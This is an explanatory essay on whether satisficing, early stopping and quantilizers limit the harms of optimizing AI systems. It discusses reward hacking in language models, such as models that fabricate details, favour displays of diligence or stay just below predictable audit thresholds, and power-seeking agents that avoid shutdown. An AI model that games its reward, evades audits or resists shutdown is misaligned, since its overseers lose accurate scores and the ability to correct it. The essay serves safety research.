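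Their agent doesn't experiment. It plans with a model of how its actions affect society, so someone has to know what the lever does before the agent starts. The theorem requires the model's error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the predicted ones, to be below

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8 ΔW²)

for every action in every state, where ΔW is the gap between the highest and lowest possible welfare. With γ = 0.99 and ε equal to 5% of that gap, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻¹². For an event with even odds, the model's probability would have to be correct to within roughly one part in a million.

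The agent also needs to know how people would feel about the states it predicts, so it simulates possible futures and asks a random sample of the population to rate them. This assumes that people can judge an entire state of society, that their preferences stay fixed, and that their ratings are comparable enough to be combined in the chosen way. The theorem does not cover judging a society by its worst-off member, because a sample could easily miss that person.

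The number of samples doesn't depend on the number of states, but it is still enormous. Take a million people, two possible actions, γ = 0.9, average utility as the measure of welfare, ε at 10% of the possible range, δ = 0.05 and a perfect model. The formulas require more than 700 million simulated outcomes to estimate the immediate welfare from each action, with over 999,000 people rating each outcome. The agent must also look 64 steps ahead, branching into about 60 billion simulated states per action at each step, so the total number of simulated states has about 700 digits.

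Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that such policies are unlikely to be a primary tool for social decisions, and they offer a weaker standard. A policy is safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, each action it might take leaves society able to achieve an expected future welfare of at least ω. This minimum applies to the best welfare still achievable after the action, which falls sharply when an agent enters a trap. If the lever is certain to be bad, pulling it reduces the best achievable welfare from 50 to 0, so a policy that might pull it is unsafe for any positive ω.

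But the definition averages over chance outcomes. If pulling the lever leads with equal probability to welfare of 1 or 0 per step, the best achievable welfare afterwards averages 50, so a floor of 40 would permit pulling it.

To make an existing policy safe, the designer estimates the long-run welfare from each action and blocks any action whose estimate doesn't exceed the required minimum by a margin for error. This works with any model and any policy, even one nobody understands, but a poor model widens the margin. With utilities between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ = 0.99, welfare cannot exceed 100. If the model estimates a probability as 50.7% when it is actually 50%, the margin is already about 141, so no action passes and the agent stops operating. A kitchen robot can safely stop, but a government that stops acting may do serious harm.

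## Does accepting a lower score protect against a badly specified objective?

Every guarantee so far concerns the score that the designer gives the agent. A kitchen robot can be within half a point of the best possible camera count and still put dirty plates back on the shelf, because it is scored on the proxy U while its owner cares about W. Some people hope that an agent that optimizes U less strongly will do less damage to W.

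A policy can get a very high score by doing what the designer wanted unusually well, or by exploiting something the designer left out. The robot that turns dirty plates over exploits the camera, and so scores higher than one that scrubs them. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a language model that learned to steer every text towards a wedding party, because the model that scored its writing gave weddings high marks.

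Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If this problem occurs mostly among the top scores, an agent that stops at 8.5 gives up little and avoids most of the risk.

### The optimizer's curse

A high score can mislead even when there is no loophole. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers three options that are all truly worth 0. The estimates of their values are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the estimates are −0.6, 0.2 and 1.1, someone who picks the highest expects 1.1 and gets 0. Over many repetitions, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. With 30 options it is about 2.04, because there are more chances of a large overestimate. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true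 values move further apart, which Smith and Winkler confirm in a 2007 correction to some of their simulated figures.

The chooser may still have picked the right option. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the error in valuing the chosen option from the regret of having chosen the wrong one. Suppose true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates have the same spread. An option is then worth, on average, half its estimate. One estimated at 2 is worth 1 and one estimated at 1 is worth 0.5, so the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice.

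The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. If the errors for one option are twice as large as for the other, an estimate of 3 for it implies an average value of only 0.6, so the option estimated at 2 is better. Smith and Winkler recommend making this kind of Bayesian correction before comparing the options. The chooser still maximizes, but uses the corrected estimates.

Accepting the first option whose estimate passes a threshold does not remove the optimizer's curse either: the chosen option still tends to be worth less than its estimate. If every option is truly worth 0 and the estimates have standard normal errors, the first estimate above 1 will be too high by 1.53 on average. The highest of three estimates would be too high by only 0.85.

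Noise of this kind makes progress look faster than it is, but it doesn't make W fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if U is W plus independent noise, and W and the noise are both normally distributed, a higher U always means a higher W on average. For W to fall, the errors have to behave differently when U is high.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw on recent mathematical work which suggests that the outcome depends mainly on whether very large errors are more common than very large true values. If they are rarer, most very high scores are deserved and optimization stays useful. If they are common enough, further optimization achieves nothing, or W starts to fall, in some cases without limit. (The proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions.)

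### What a tolerance guarantees in the worst case

Suppose that U and W differ by at most η for every policy. Let π be any policy within ε of the best by U, and let π* be the best policy by W. Then

W(π) ≥ U(π) − η ≥ U(π*) − ε − η ≥ W(π*) − ε − 2η

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because no policy, including π*, scores more than ε above π on U. So a policy that is ε-optimal for U is (ε + 2η)-optimal for W. For a maximizer, ε is 0, so the loss is at most 2η.

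The loss can be as large as the formula allows. Suppose the camera's scores are wrong by at most 0.2 points, and it gives the best policy, truly worth 9.5, the highest score of 9.3. A maximizer might choose another policy that also scores 9.3 but is worth only 9.1. A robot with ε = 0.5 might choose one that scores 8.8 and is worth 8.6. The maximizer loses 0.4 and the tolerant robot loses 0.9, so in the worst case tolerance only adds to the loss.

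A fixed threshold does no better by this measure. An agent that accepts any score of at least M is guaranteed a W of at least M − η, but a maximizer has the same guarantee if some policy reaches M.

These guarantees are informative only when η is small. The plate-turning policy scores 10 and is worth nothing to the owner, so η is 10, and the formula allows a loss of 20 on a task worth less than 10. The formula can also overstate the possible loss. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount everywhere. If a camera always counts two plates too many, its count still ranks every policy correctly, and a robot can maximize that count without any loss.

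The proof assumes nothing about which acceptable policy the agent picks. Tolerance can look much better if we know more about that choice. Suppose the robot knows 1,000 routines. Ninety are real ways of washing up, which score between 8.5 and 9.5, with an average of 9, and are worth what they score. Ten are tricks worth nothing, and the other 900 routines score below 8.5. The tricks might be ways of turning plates over, which score 10, or ways of wiping them with a greasy cloth, which leave them looking white enough to score 9. Both kinds take less effort than washing. The table gives the average value to the owner.

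| How the robot chooses | Tricks score 10 | Tricks score 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 | 9.5 |
| At random among scores of at least 8.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Least effort among scores of at least 8.5 | 0 | 0 |

Of these cases, accepting a lower score helps only when the tricks have the highest scores and the robot chooses at random. If the tricks score lower, a robot that chooses at random may pick one that a maximizer would have passed over. A robot that looks for the easiest acceptable routine finds the tricks wherever they are in the ranking. Accepting a lower score therefore protects W only if the errors are concentrated among the top scorers and the agent's way of choosing avoids them. A quantilizer specifies how the agent chooses, while a bare threshold leaves this open.

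### When U rises and W turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimising a proxy more strongly first raises and then lowers the true reward. They used small simulated tasks such as grids and trees, with proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

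Their explanation is geometric. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The possible policies fill a solid with flat sides, and each reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction that increases that reward fastest. If the arrows for U and W are less than 90° apart, moving along the U arrow raises W too. Eventually the path reaches a side of the solid and has to turn along it in a direction that still raises U but may lower W.

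In a simplified kitchen with only two coordinates, the robot spends x hours arranging plates for the camera and y hours scrubbing. It has enough hot water for 4 hours of scrubbing and can arrange plates for up to 10 hours. Let U = x + y and W = y − x/2, where W falls with x because the robot's greasy grippers leave marks on the plates it arranges. Starting from zero, the quickest way to raise U is to increase x and y together. After 4 hours of each, U is 8 and W is 2. The hot water has then run out, so only more arranging can raise U. After 10 hours of arranging, U is 14 and W is −1.

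Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for early stopping. The designer supplies an angle θ and assumes that the U and W arrows are no further apart than that. Training stops as soon as

gain in U per unit of distance moved < sin θ × (length of the U arrow)

Below this rate, the path has turned so far from the U arrow that W could be falling, for some W whose arrow is within the angle θ of the U arrow. In the kitchen, the U arrow has a length of 1.41 and the true angle is about 72°, so the threshold rate is 1.34. The robot continues while x and y rise together, because U gains 1.41 per unit of distance. It stops once only x can rise, because U would then gain only 1 per unit, and this leaves W at its peak of 2.

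This standard depends on how fast U is rising, whereas those set by ε and M depend on how high U is. An agent that stopped on reaching M = 8 would end at the same point, but only because the designer happened to choose a threshold that matches the hot water supply.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. The rule has to guard against every W that the angle permits. If arranging the plates helps the owner, so that W = y + x/2, a robot that assumes 72° still stops after 4 hours of each task, with W at 6, although W could have reached 9. If the designer assumes too small an angle, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops early.

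### Evidence from language models

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which is a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues had one large reward model stand in for people. Its verdicts served as W, and smaller reward models trained on those verdicts served as U. As models of the GPT-3 generation optimized U, W rose, peaked and fell. When the model generated n answers and kept the one with the highest U, the gain in W followed

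gain = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and has vanished at twice that distance. Larger reward models, and more data to train them on, improved the results.

Newer models show the same pattern in some settings. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions according to lists of criteria, with a weaker model as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.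 If the stronger judge had only been too strict, its scores would have been lower throughout training but would not have declined in this way, although its errors could have changed as the model changed.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They found that W mostly levelled off instead and hardly fell, although between 41% and 66% of the gain in U was not matched by a gain in W.

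Some bad behaviours don't show up in that average. Models trained against one reward model invented details about non-existent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The rate was already 83% to 95% before this training. Another reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and the models trained against it left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. They usually explained how to look up the answer instead.

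W can also fall almost from the start. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, while its reward rose and its answers sounded more and more like a lawyer's. The sample is small, but by the end of training accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points.

These differences fit Wahi's argument that the shape of the curve depends on where a proxy's errors lie, not just on the proxy being imperfect. A small change can reach an error close to the starting point. In one of Wahi's examples, a revised prompt copied the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

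All this makes it hard to choose a stopping point from U alone. In the medical run, U was still rising at step 240, and only the stronger judge's grades showed the peak. That judge costs 20 times as much per word, so it is too expensive for scoring every answer but affordable for occasional checks.

### A limit on optimization, or a better objective?

Maier and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. Training never makes a model satisfy its objective exactly, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are all finite. The objective also never captures exactly what the developer wants. Because the two can differ in so many ways, they consider it plausible that, by default, optimizing beyond some point does harm. Nobody can work out in advance where the harm begins, because that would require a formal description of W. Maier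 and colleagues therefore recommend that developers stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limit the model's capacity.

Much of this argument depends on the words "in advance". Yang and colleagues could watch W fall and go back to the version from step 240. Maier and colleagues worry about agents that resist correction once they are capable enough, since preserving themselves and gaining resources would help them score well on almost any objective. If designers found the peak only after that point, it would be too late to go back to it.

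But nobody can say how strict the limit has to be without knowing where the breaking point is. A margin more than large enough for the medical model would have been far too small for the legal one. A very strict limit is safer but, like Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, gives up more of the benefit.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, support the case for a limit by proving that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective over outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. This remedy limits what the agent can do, whereas accepting a lower score leaves a capable agent just as able to find a harmful policy that scores well enough.

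The opposing view is that designers should improve U or check the agent's work more often, and several of the same experiments support it. Yang and colleagues randomly left out some of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always raised the score. With about half left out, the 8-billion-parameter model's science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a reward model that adapts as the language model changes, so that the language model cannot keep exploiting a fixed weakness, such as a high score for apologies.

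Wang and colleagues tested oversight by auditing a random sample of answers, replacing U with W and adding a penalty for large gaps between the two. Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected penalty, and the rare ones were barely better than no audits. When the audits instead targeted answers above a known level of suspicion, slightly more answers than expected fell just below that level, which is an early sign that models learn to stay under a threshold they can predict.

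Improving the objective has diminishing returns, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the best achievable gain in W grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. The amount of optimization that is useful also grows only with the logarithm of the data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but by less each time.

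A designer can combine the two approaches, but both depend on scarce measurements of W. The designer needs these measurements to decide where to stop, and could also use them to improve U. Accepting a lower score seems most useful when measuring W at every step is impractical, or when the first bad outcome would be irreversible.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing optimizing with satisficing both in AI and in the economy that produces it. Satisficing here means meeting several thresholds at once, such as minimum standards of health and education and limits on environmental damage, without trading one off against another. The proposal comes from the post-growth school of economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries.

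Several thresholds can rule out policies that a single score would allow, but only if they cover what matters. A robot that must show ten white plates, break none and keep the floor dry can meet all three thresholds by turning dirty plates over. It would fail only if the designer also required the plates to be clean.

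## Would a satisficer stay a satisficer, and would it seek less power?

So far, the kitchen robot has kept the decision rule its designer gave it. A more capable agent might be able to rewrite its own program, or build a second agent to do its work. A designer who chose a satisficing rule for safety would want to know whether such an agent would keep it.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer might not stay one. His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. Suppose the score is the number of paperclips the agent makes, and the threshold is 9. The agent can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made 10. It doesn't need to turn the universe into paperclips or keep recounting the ones it has.

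But a maximizer of the same score would meet the threshold too. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one, so

E[U, if an agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U, if an agent satisfices U]

If a satisficer has a plan that is good enough, handing the plan to a maximizer is also good enough, unless other agents penalize maximizers for being maximizers. The plan may be long and complicated, while an agent that can edit its own code may find it easy to become a maximizer. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless the designer has found very good criteria for ruling this out. Readers of the essay added that a satisficer that cannot edit itself could still build a separate maximizer, which might carry on after the satisficer stopped.

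The word "want" in the title is too strong for this part of the argument. The inequality shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer, but gives it no reason to change if its current rule already meets the threshold.

### Sally's paperclips

One reader of the essay gave an example in which the satisficer does have a reason. Sally the Satisficer, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down.

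Sally knows that after a win she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her threshold. Her expected prize is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would choose the 10 after a win, so its expected prize is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. So before the coin toss, Sally can meet her threshold by becoming a maximizer but not by staying a satisficer.

The example works only for thresholds above 8.5 and up to 9. At 8.5 or below, Sally's expected prize is high enough, and above 9 even a maximizer's is too low. The example also depends on Sally deciding one step at a time. If she could choose a complete strategy before the show and stick to it, she would choose "refuse the 9" and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong accepted this but was not much reassured, because a satisficer that plans this way often behaves like a maximizer. Another reader replied that such an agent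 is still closer to a satisficer, because several strategies may be above the threshold and it can still choose among them.

A smaller change would also be enough. Sally could raise her threshold to 10 if she wins the toss, much as Simon's house seller sets a different acceptance price for each day. But she would have to calculate that threshold, whereas the rule "always take the best option" works in any game show.

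### Two places to put the threshold

Another objection is that Sally's threshold applies to the expected number of paperclips. Armstrong's satisficer in effect ranks plans by min(E[paperclips], 9), so it accepts any plan whose expected number is at least 9. One such plan has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise produces none. Its expected number is 10, but the agent will almost certainly make none.

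The alternative is to cap the paperclip count itself, so that the objective is E[min(paperclips, 9)]. An agent with this objective would reject the gamble and make 9 paperclips. It would also have no reason to rewrite itself before the game show, because a prize of 10 counts as 9 and both strategies are worth 8.5.

Armstrong answers that an agent of this kind is already a maximizer, with a utility function that stops rising at 9. By the end of the exchange, Armstrong and the main critic agreed that an agent with a threshold on its expected score tends to become a maximizer, while an agent with a cap on its score is one from the start. They still disagreed about which of the two should be called a "satisficer".

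Having several thresholds doesn't avoid the problem. Armstrong suggests combining them into one score, the smallest margin by which the agent exceeds any of its thresholds. If some policy meets them all, an agent that maximizes this score will too. A reader replied that the more things an agent has to keep above a minimum, the harder it is to neglect something else people value. That may be true, but it is an argument for a better objective, which would also improve a maximizer.

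### What a threshold leaves open

Armstrong later decided that the bigger problem is that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. Suppose an agent needs an expected score of 0.5, and pressing a button in one minute will make one paperclip. It could press the button, or it could turn itself into a maximizer of paperclips, or of almost anything else, as long as the button still gets pressed. It could also send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese, and press the button afterwards. All of these plans meet the threshold. The rule doesn't define the "minimum" that people imagine a satisficer will do, so the designer has to add that separately.

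Some obvious additions fail. Armstrong tried requiring the agent to keep its expected score above the threshold once it got there. The agent could satisfy this by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, since its estimate could not fall without new information.

An upper limit does more to keep an agent a satisficer. One reader of the 2011 essay proposed an agent that is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. Becoming a maximizer would raise the expected number above 11, so this agent would rather stay as it is. Armstrong later made the same point about doubly bounded agents, which have a lower and an upper limit on their expected score.

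However, these limits apply only to expected output. If a maximizer would make a million paperclips, a device with a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting one has an expected output of 10, which is within the limits. The doubly bounded agent does not need to become a maximizer, but it may still take a small chance of creating one.

### Painting one car pink

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes what a designer might hope for instead. If a mild optimizer is asked to paint one car pink, it paints one car and then stops.

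A utility function with a maximum does not produce this behaviour. Suppose the utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so extra pink cars add nothing. The agent can never be certain that it has succeeded, and it prefers a plan with a 99.99% chance of success to one with a 99.9% chance. If using a little more energy always makes success slightly more likely, the agent has a reason to use all the energy it can reach. It might even paint everything pink in case something has gone wrong with the first car.

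The robot at the sink would behave the same way if its goal were to have at least one clean plate. Scrubbing one plate gives it a 95% chance of success, scrubbing two gives 99.75%, and scrubbing three gives 99.99%. A robot that maximizes this chance will scrub all ten plates and then look for more.

A threshold on the probability removes this pressure. If the robot accepts any policy with at least a 95% chance of success, it can scrub one plate and stop. But a policy with a 99.999999% chance also passes, regardless of its effects on the rest of the kitchen, so the threshold permits mild behaviour without requiring it.

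Yudkowsky calls a decision rule reflectively consistent if an agent following it would be content to keep it, and reflectively stable if the agent would not choose to replace it. A satisficing rule is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer is happy to build another satisficer but may be just as happy to build a maximizer. A maximizer's rule is normally stable, since almost any change would lower its expected score.

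Forbidding self-modification would not be enough to keep a satisficer mild. When planning, an agent often has to pick from a ranked list, and taking the top item may be as easy as taking a random one near the top. An agent that avoids effort might also delegate. Yudkowsky compares this agent to a lazy but very intelligent person who at some point finds it easier to build an AI than to do the work. Yudkowsky sees more promise in the quantilizer, because it draws at random from a range of options instead of accepting any option that is good enough, which makes it less likely to become a maximizer.

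### Counting the goals that favour staying on

A satisficer might be dangerous even if it never changes its rule. Maier and colleagues point out that survival and resources help with almost any objective, so agents with very different goals may all seek power. Theorists call this instrumental convergence. Work by Alexander Turner and colleagues gives reasons to doubt that an agent with modest standards would need less power.

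*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) studies agents that maximize reward in an MDP. It measures a state's power by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. The switched-off state has little power because the agent can reach only one outcome from it. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, staying on is optimal for most reward functions.

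Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the tendency to seek power depends on whether changing an agent's goal can redirect its behaviour, not on whether the agent maximizes. A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some fixed way of swapping the outcomes' scores always turns a goal that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

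Their smallest example is the video game Pac-Man, but the robot's off switch works equally well. Suppose the robot can either let its owner switch it off or stay on and end up washing pans or polishing cutlery. The designer can assign scores of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways. Here is how a maximizer behaves, compared with a satisficer that has a threshold of 3 and picks at random from the outcomes that meet it.

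| Off | Pans | Cutlery | Maximizer's chance of shutdown | Satisficer's chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

The maximizer stays on in four of the six cases. In the other two, shutdown has the best score. Each of these two assignments can be turned into two that favour staying on by swapping shutdown's score with the score for pans or for cutlery. The satisficer is more likely to stay on than to shut down in two cases, and equally likely to do either in the other four.

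Turner and Tadepalli proved more generally that if n such swaps are available and always lead to different results, at least n times as many score assignments favour B as favour A. With 500 outcomes that require staying on and one that doesn't, the ratio is at least 500 to 1.

Each robot has a one-in-three chance of shutting down, averaged over the six assignments. This is true of any rule that always picks an outcome based only on the scores, because each outcome receives each score equally often. A lower threshold spreads the robot's choices more evenly within each assignment but can't change the average.

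This averaging can make a satisficer better or worse than a maximizer for a particular goal. If the designer succeeds in making shutdown the best outcome, the maximizer always shuts down, but if shutdown is second best, it never does. The satisficer shuts down half the time in both cases.

### Which rules the theorem covers

The theorem applies to any rule that depends only on the expected scores of the available options. It covers agents that minimize their score, agents that are exponentially more likely to pick higher-scoring options, and agents that draw a few options at random and take the best. It also covers a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every option the same probability.

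An unequal base distribution can reverse the result. Suppose the robot imitates people who nearly always allow shutdown, so its base distribution gives shutdown a 98% probability and the other two outcomes 1% each. If the robot draws from the top tenth of this distribution, it shuts down 100% of the time when shutdown has the highest score, 90% when it is second and 80% when it is last. Swapping the scores no longer redirects the robot from one outcome to another, because the swap doesn't change the base distribution.

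For the theorem to apply, the larger set of options must also contain copies of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the names of outcomes can turn an option in one set into an option in the other. Suppose that staying on offers only two uncertain plans, one with a 70% chance of pans and a 30% chance of cutlery, and the other with the chances reversed. Neither is a copy of certain shutdown. With scores of 10, 8 and 0, a maximizer now shuts down in four cases out of six. It does so whenever shutdown scores 10 or 8, because the better plan is then worth at most 7.

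Turner and Tadepalli also distinguish choosing an outcome at random from acting at random. They compare the first to driving to a random destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. A robot that presses buttons at random is unlikely to get past a locked door, but one that picks a random outcome may well pick one on the other side and work out how to open the door.

For the same reason, an agent that falls short through lack of ability differs from a capable satisficer, which falls short by choice and remains fully retargetable. DQN, an early deep-learning system for playing video games, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. No change to its rewards could send it to the other rooms, so it wasn't retargetable towards them. Turner and Tadepalli expect learning algorithms to become more retargetable as they improve, because people want systems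 they can direct to many tasks.

### Within ε of the optimum

The threshold of 3 in the robot's example is fixed. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also considers agents that may fall short of the optimum by up to ε per step. If one action leads to more power than another and is also more often optimal, then for some positive ε the corresponding inequalities hold for ε-optimal policies.

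The theorem guarantees only that such an ε exists. Turner warns that ε may be extremely small, and says the results therefore don't seem very interesting in practice. If ε is instead as large as the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward, every policy is acceptable and the comparison is uninformative.

The robot's three outcomes illustrate the cases in between. Suppose each outcome gives a fixed reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1, at every step for ever, and the robot puts almost all the weight on long-run reward. The table shows how often each choice is acceptable.

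| ε | Shutdown is acceptable | Staying on is acceptable | Both are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 76% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 96% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In this example, staying on remains ahead for every ε below 1, so the result holds for large tolerances too. But with ε = 0.5, the robot could stay on or not in three quarters of cases, and Turner's theorem doesn't determine which it would choose. Turner notes that a tie-breaking rule might make an ε-optimal agent less likely to seek power.

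### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

All of these results count possible goals, but designers do not pick goals at random. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* counts each permuted goal equally, but notes that people may be more likely to specify some goals than others. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though the paper suggests that it may still be hard to avoid reward functions that encourage harmful power-seeking.

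*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) takes this objection further. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options multiplies the permutations that favour crime without making a crime any likelier. Thorstad thinks the same may be true of an AI system that has learned reasonably good values from reasonably good training.

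Thorstad also proposes replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most permuted goals favour entering it. If the robot could choose from eight kinds of sleep and two kinds of work, for example, its average chance of sleeping would rise to 80%. Either this trick makes agents safe, or a sensible agent would see that all eight kinds of sleep are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

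This is a strong objection to using the theorems to predict how agents will behave. It is a weaker defence of satisficing as a safety measure, because it applies equally to maximizers. If training reliably gives agents good goals, a maximizer may be safe too. If it doesn't, lowering the standard still doesn't favour outcomes in which the agent has less power.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between Turner's and Thorstad's, finding some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but showing that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power. Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility, so these conclusions do not automatically extend to satisficers.

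### Choosing among the acceptable plans

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician who works on agents that aim at a target instead of maximizing, accepts that Turner's argument applies to ordinary satisficers and quantilizers. But he disputes Turner's broader claim that no clever scheme based on expected utility escapes these incentives. He saw no formal proof of this claim and suspected a hidden assumption that the agent picks at random among acceptable plans. He would have the agent choose among them using explicit safety criteria.

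Turner and Tadepalli do give a proof. It requires that the choice depend only on expected scores, but the choice need not be random. For example, a robot that always picks the outcome with a score closest to 5 uses no randomness, and it chooses shutdown in two of the six cases, just as a maximizer does. A safety criterion uses other information, so the theorem doesn't cover Heitzig's proposal, though not for the reason Heitzig gave.

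Suppose the robot shuts down whenever shutdown scores at least 3, and otherwise takes the outcome with the highest score. It shuts down in four cases out of six, twice as many as the maximizer. With a threshold of 7, it shuts down in only two, because a score of 5 no longer passes. A lower threshold gives the robot more plans to select from using the safety criterion, but does not reduce power-seeking by itself.

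In this example, the designer has told the robot which outcome involves the least power. A real agent would need to measure power for itself. It could count the states it can still reach, but Heitzig notes that this may take too much computation and is looking for approximations.

Turner's thesis develops another measure, attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Agents trained with this penalty caused fewer side effects in small grid worlds and in environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and interact. But Turner doubts that the remaining questions about the method matter much for AI alignment.

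Heitzig gives another reason not to leave the choice to chance: unsafe plans may be common among the acceptable ones. If a tenth of the plans that meet the threshold are dangerous, a robot that picks one at random every day has about a 96% chance of picking at least one dangerous plan within a month.

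## How does a quantilizer limit optimization?

A random draw from the acceptable plans is only as safe as the plans in the draw. A quantilizer therefore draws from a base distribution that the designer presumes fairly safe. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in 2015 and presented it at a workshop in 2016. It works as follows:

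1. Rank the actions in the base distribution D by their expected score U.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until they make up a fraction q of D's probability.
3. Draw one of the kept actions at random, with the same relative probabilities as in D.

With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the whole of D. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that are possible under D.

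Suppose the kitchen robot's designer has recorded 1,000 people washing ten plates each. One of them turned the dirty plates over, which scored 10 on the camera but was worth nothing to the owner. The other 999 washed properly. Their scores are spread evenly between 8 and 9.5, and the value of each person's work to the owner equals its score.

| q | Chance of turning the plates over | Average score (U) | Average value to the owner (W) |
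|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 8.75 | 8.74 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9.43 | 9.33 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.54 | 8.54 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10 | 0 |

With q = 0.1, the robot serves its owner better than the average person in the recordings. With q = 0.01, the camera score is higher still, but the owner gets less. The best q here is about 0.11, but only someone who already knew about the trick could have worked that out.

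### At most 1/q times as often

To draw from the top tenth, the quantilizer discards nine tenths of D's probability and scales up the rest tenfold. In general, it takes each action it keeps with probability D(a)/q and never takes the ones it discards. An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over, which is at most D(a)/q. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Now let C(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that U leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Then

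E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)C(a) = E_D[C]/q

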